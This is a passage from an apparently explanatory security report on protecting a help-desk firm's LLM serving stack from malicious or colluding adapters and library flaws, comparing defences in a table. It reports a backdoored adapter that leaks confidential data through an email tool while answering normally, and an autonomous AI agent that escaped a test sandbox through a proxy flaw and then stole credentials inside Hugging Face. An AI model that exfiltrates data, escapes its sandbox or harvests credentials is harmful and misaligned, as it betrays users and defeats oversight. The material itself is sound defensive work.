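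A firm can at least keep its own record of a dangerous combination. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) proposes this for coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs. In its example, developers had turned off approval prompts on machines that could reach a production database. Neither condition was a software defect, and the agents did no damage, but together the two conditions let an agent delete important data without approval. The proposed record lists the parts, the harm they make possible, an owner and the evidence needed to close it. Applied to adapters, the record would stay open until a test showed that the server could no longer load the harmful pair, though it would protect only the firm that wrote it.

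If the help-desk firm's two adapters fail their joint test, the engineer should first tell Hugging Face, which can disable both repositories. The report should include both commits, the file hashes, the merge settings and the results for all four versions of the model. The engineer should not first comment publicly on either adapter's page, because one of the accounts may belong to an attacker, who could then upload a changed copy. If Hugging Face finds no sign of malice, the engineer can ask both authors to warn users on their model cards, and can submit the case to AVID as a public reference for others.

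## Limiting the damage from combinations that no one has checked

No firm can review every combination of adapters and library versions, so it also needs measures that work against flaws nobody has found yet. The six measures below are listed roughly in order of how much protection they give for their cost, starting with the most, a judgement based on how the known attacks work.

### Loading models in isolation

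Both trust_remote_code and weights_only have failed to block code they were meant to block. Pluto Security therefore advises engineers to treat any function that loads a model as one that can run code, whatever its safety settings. The loading process should run in a container that holds no credentials, has access to few files and cannot open outside connections. Malicious code may still run there, but it cannot steal credentials from the container or send data out.

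A breach at Hugging Face shows why credentials matter. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's data-processing machines in July. The intruder, an autonomous AI agent, gained deeper control of that machine, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend.

A loader that must download from the Hub can't be cut off from the network completely, so the firm has to separate downloading from loading. One job fetches the files over the network at their pinned commits without opening them, and a second job with no network access opens them from a read-only folder. If a private model needs a Hub password, only the first job has it. That job should fetch only the repositories in the inventory. If it automatically followed every reference in a configuration file, it could fetch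 the attacker's second repository in CVE-2026-4372 along with the model.

KServe, a platform for serving models on Kubernetes (software that runs containers across many machines), already separates downloading a model from running it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) describes how a helper container downloads the model to a shared folder and exits before the server starts. This doesn't isolate the server, because Kubernetes gives both containers the same network connection, and a rule that blocked the server's outgoing traffic would normally block the download too. Packaging the model as a container image avoids this conflict, because Kubernetes fetches images outside that connection.

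Kliukovkin timed both methods with 140 gigabytes of files, about the size of a model with 70 billion parameters. The first start took 76 minutes from an image and 39 minutes with an ordinary download. Later starts on the same machine took 12 seconds from the image, which was still on disk, and 41 minutes with the ordinary method, which downloaded everything again. Checking hashes during the download added less than 0.1% to its time, but checking them afterwards added 53%.

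Isolation mostly inconveniences engineers who try out new models. They can no longer load a model by its Hub name and must request a download first. For the help-desk firm, this inconvenience arises mainly on the training machine, where isolation is also most useful.

A container shares its host's operating-system kernel, so a flaw in the kernel can let code escape from the container. A disposable virtual machine separates the code from the host more strongly. A serving process also has to receive questions and return answers, so malicious code inside it could read customers' messages and pass them to an attacker who sends an ordinary request.

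Any exception to the network block is another weak point. According to *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026), the agent that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from a closed test environment at OpenAI through a flaw in a package proxy, a server that passes on software downloads.

Files can also outlast the process that saved them. CVE-2026-80047 leaves unapproved Python files in a cache, which CERT/CC advises users to inspect or clear. Giving each container its own cache and deleting that cache after use clears the files automatically.

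Loading a model in isolation can also test it if software records what the model does, as ModelShield does. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) reports such a test on 77,974 models from the Hub, of which 23 looked suspicious. The researchers excluded models that needed additional packages, about 12% of their collection. A firm worried about combinations should include such models in its own tests.

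### Restricting files, fields and packages

The next measure is to accept weights only in formats that cannot carry code, such as safetensors. The download job can reject everything else before a loader opens it. The job should check each file's contents as well as its name, since anyone can rename a pickle file. This restriction adds little work for a recent model, but an older one may exist only as a pickle file, and someone then has to convert it in a disposable container or do without it.

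This rule fails if it covers only the main weights. The cache files in CVE-2026-71281 are not weights, and engineers may consider them harmless by-products. Corgea recommends regenerating such caches inside the job that will use them, which takes computing time but removes the need to trust a shared file. A file that contains no code can also be harmful, as in CVE-2025-62164.

The help-desk firm can permit only known configuration fields more easily than the transformers library can, because the firm uses one model design and the library has to support hundreds. The firm's engineer can take the list of fields from the reviewed base model and leave out auto_map, which that model doesn't need. The download job should then write a new configuration file containing only the permitted fields. If it checked the original file and passed it on, the checker and the library might interpret an oddly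 written file differently, just as vLLM's two parsers interpreted the same address differently.

Each new model will have unfamiliar fields, and someone has to find out what they do before permitting them. Under pressure, people may approve fields without checking. Any permitted field that holds a path, class name or repository name also needs a list of acceptable values.

Removing unused optional packages takes only minutes. On the training machine, the engineer would uninstall the kernels package and stop requesting the "all" extra of transformers. A short test will show whether the model runs more slowly without kernels. Rebuilding the container or installing another package that depends on kernels can reinstall it, so the build should fail if it is present.

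Keeping unused features off also limits the damage. vLLM's *Security* warns operators never to turn on development mode in production, because one of the routes it adds lets a client run arbitrary internal engine functions.

### An approved list of adapters

An approved list prevents clients from choosing what the server loads. vLLM offers routes for loading adapters at run time only if the operator turns on two settings, --enable-lora and VLLM_ALLOW_RUNTIME_LORA_UPDATING. Its documentation warns that this kind of loading "is not a secure operation". Red Hat (2026) recommends leaving the second setting off and loading approved adapters by hash from a private store at start-up. With that setting on, a client that reached these routes could load a malicious adapter, use it and unload it in three requests.

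An approved list makes a service less flexible. NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters* describes Dynamo, a serving system that can load adapters directly from the Hub without a restart. A firm with an approved list has to test each new adapter and restart the server. That hardly matters with two adapters, but it is unworkable for a service whose customers supply their own. Such a service can at least refuse to apply adapters from different customers to the same answer.

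A list that approves adapters one at a time would allow two adapters that are harmful only when combined. Each entry should therefore be a set of adapters that have been tested together, recorded with its merge recipe. The server should refuse any other set, even if every adapter in it appears in an approved set.

The list is also only as reliable as the tests used to approve its entries. Red Hat reproduced an attack in which a 35-megabyte adapter made a small Qwen model email confidential drug data to an outsider. The model handled two ordinary requests correctly but leaked data on both requests that contained confidential material. An engineer who tested it only on ordinary requests would have approved it. Testers would have a better chance of catching such an adapter if they added invented confidential data to their requests and watched what the model did with it.

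Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose automating admission with a gate that checks signed claims about an adapter or other component, such as where its data came from and what scanners found.

### What a signature proves

To sign a model, the publisher computes a hash of each file, lists the hashes and signs the list with a private key. A user checks the signature with the matching public certificate, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list. A match proves that the holder of the key signed these files and that nobody has changed them since. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends checking again immediately before loading.

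The signature has to cover the whole folder. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* found that an attacker could still alter the templates and metadata when only some files were signed, and that signing the entire bundle and checking it when the model runs would have prevented the attack. For an adapter, the folder includes adapter_config.json, which holds the scaling constant α.

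A signature on one adapter cannot show that it is safe to combine with another. Someone who publishes a colluding pair of adapters can sign both, and both signatures will be valid because the files are exactly what that person published. Kliukovkin describes a related weakness, in which an attacker who controls the storage can replace a model with an older version that the same publisher signed, unless the user also checks the version.

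Even a valid signature may cover a different file from the one the server runs. Many people run compressed copies of a model, usually made by someone other than the original publisher. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of GGUF files, a common format for such copies. None recorded enough information for an outsider to repeat the compression and confirm the result, partly because GGUF has no field for the build environment. In a trial on four repositories, they recreated seven of eight compressed files exactly, but only after working out details that the model cards omitted.

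A firm can sign the combinations it has tested. CoSAI's paper allows for signed claims about a model's properties, such as a test score. The help-desk firm's engineer could sign a statement listing the hashes of the base model and both adapters, the merge settings and the result of the joint test. The server would then start only with a set that has such a statement. The signature would prove that the engineer approved the set, though the test could still have missed something.

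Adoption of model signing is uneven. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that since March 2025 the company has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue. IBM offers signatures for its Granite models but calls the feature experimental in *Signature verification*. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) and Google's model-sharing site Kaggle have built a prototype that signs models automatically during upload.

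*An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 Hub repositories, or 0.21%. That figure is old, and a signed commit is not the same as a signed model. Checking signatures is still largely up to the user. Kliukovkin has proposed that KServe check them during the download, but the proposal was under review in July 2026.

### Filtering what the model produces

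An output filter checks each answer before the customer sees it, using fixed rules or a second model. It is the only one of the six measures that checks what the running combination does. The filter adds delay, requires more computation, and sometimes blocks harmless answers. It also makes showing an answer word by word harder, because a harmful passage may be recognisable only once it is complete.

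In Red Hat's demonstration, the user saw a normal reply while the model sent the data through its email tool. A filter on the visible text would probably have missed this. If a model can use tools, the firm should also check how the model uses them, preferably with a strict rule such as allowing email only to listed addresses.

The engineer can test the help-desk assistant's filter on any harmful answers saved from the joint adapter test, in both English and German, because a filter that works well in English may miss the same content in German.

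### Which measures stop which flaws

The table compares the measures with six flaws from earlier sections. Its entries apply to a system where the vulnerable versions are installed, the loading and serving processes have no credentials or outbound access, and the approved list covers whole sets of adapters. An asterisk marks a judgement.

| Flaw | Isolation | Code-free weights | Known fields | Unused packages removed | Approved adapter sets | Output filter |
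|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-4372 (transformers and kernels) | Prevented | Missed | Prevented | Prevented | Missed | Missed |
| CVE-2026-22807 (vLLM and auto_map) | Limited | Missed | Prevented* | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| CVE-2026-71281 (PEFT cache files) | Limited | Missed* | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| CVE-2025-62164 (sparse tensors) | Limited* | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
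| CVE-2026-48746 (API-key bypass) | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Limited* | Missed |
| Colluding LoRA | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Prevented* | Limited* |

Isolation affects the most flaws. It prevents the attack through kernels because the loader can no longer reach the repository that holds the harmful code. In CVE-2026-22807, the code may arrive in the model's own repository, so it can still run, but there is less for it to steal. The table cell for the sparse-tensor flaw is a judgement because isolation would contain an attacker's code but would not stop a request from crashing the server.

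Two of the other judgements depend on how strictly the firm applies a rule. A field list stops CVE-2026-22807 only if it leaves out auto_map, and a rule on file formats would stop the PEFT attack if it also covered caches. Code-free weights look useless in the table only because none of these six attacks hides code in a weights file. They would be the most direct protection against an ordinary malicious pickle file.

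Approved sets stop a colluding pair only if the joint test reveals the harm. It should, because the pair needs no secret trigger. The harm appears in the text of the answer, so the filter has a fair chance of catching it, but the firm can only guess how often the filter would succeed until it measures the rate.

None of the measures prevents the API-key bypass, because the attacker sends a request and needs no malicious file. An approved list limits the damage only by keeping run-time loading off, which stops an intruder from adding an adapter. The firm still needs the upgrade and the proxy. The routes that vLLM lists as never requiring a key include /invocations, which can be used to query the model, and /pause, which lets anyone who can reach it stop the server from generating text.
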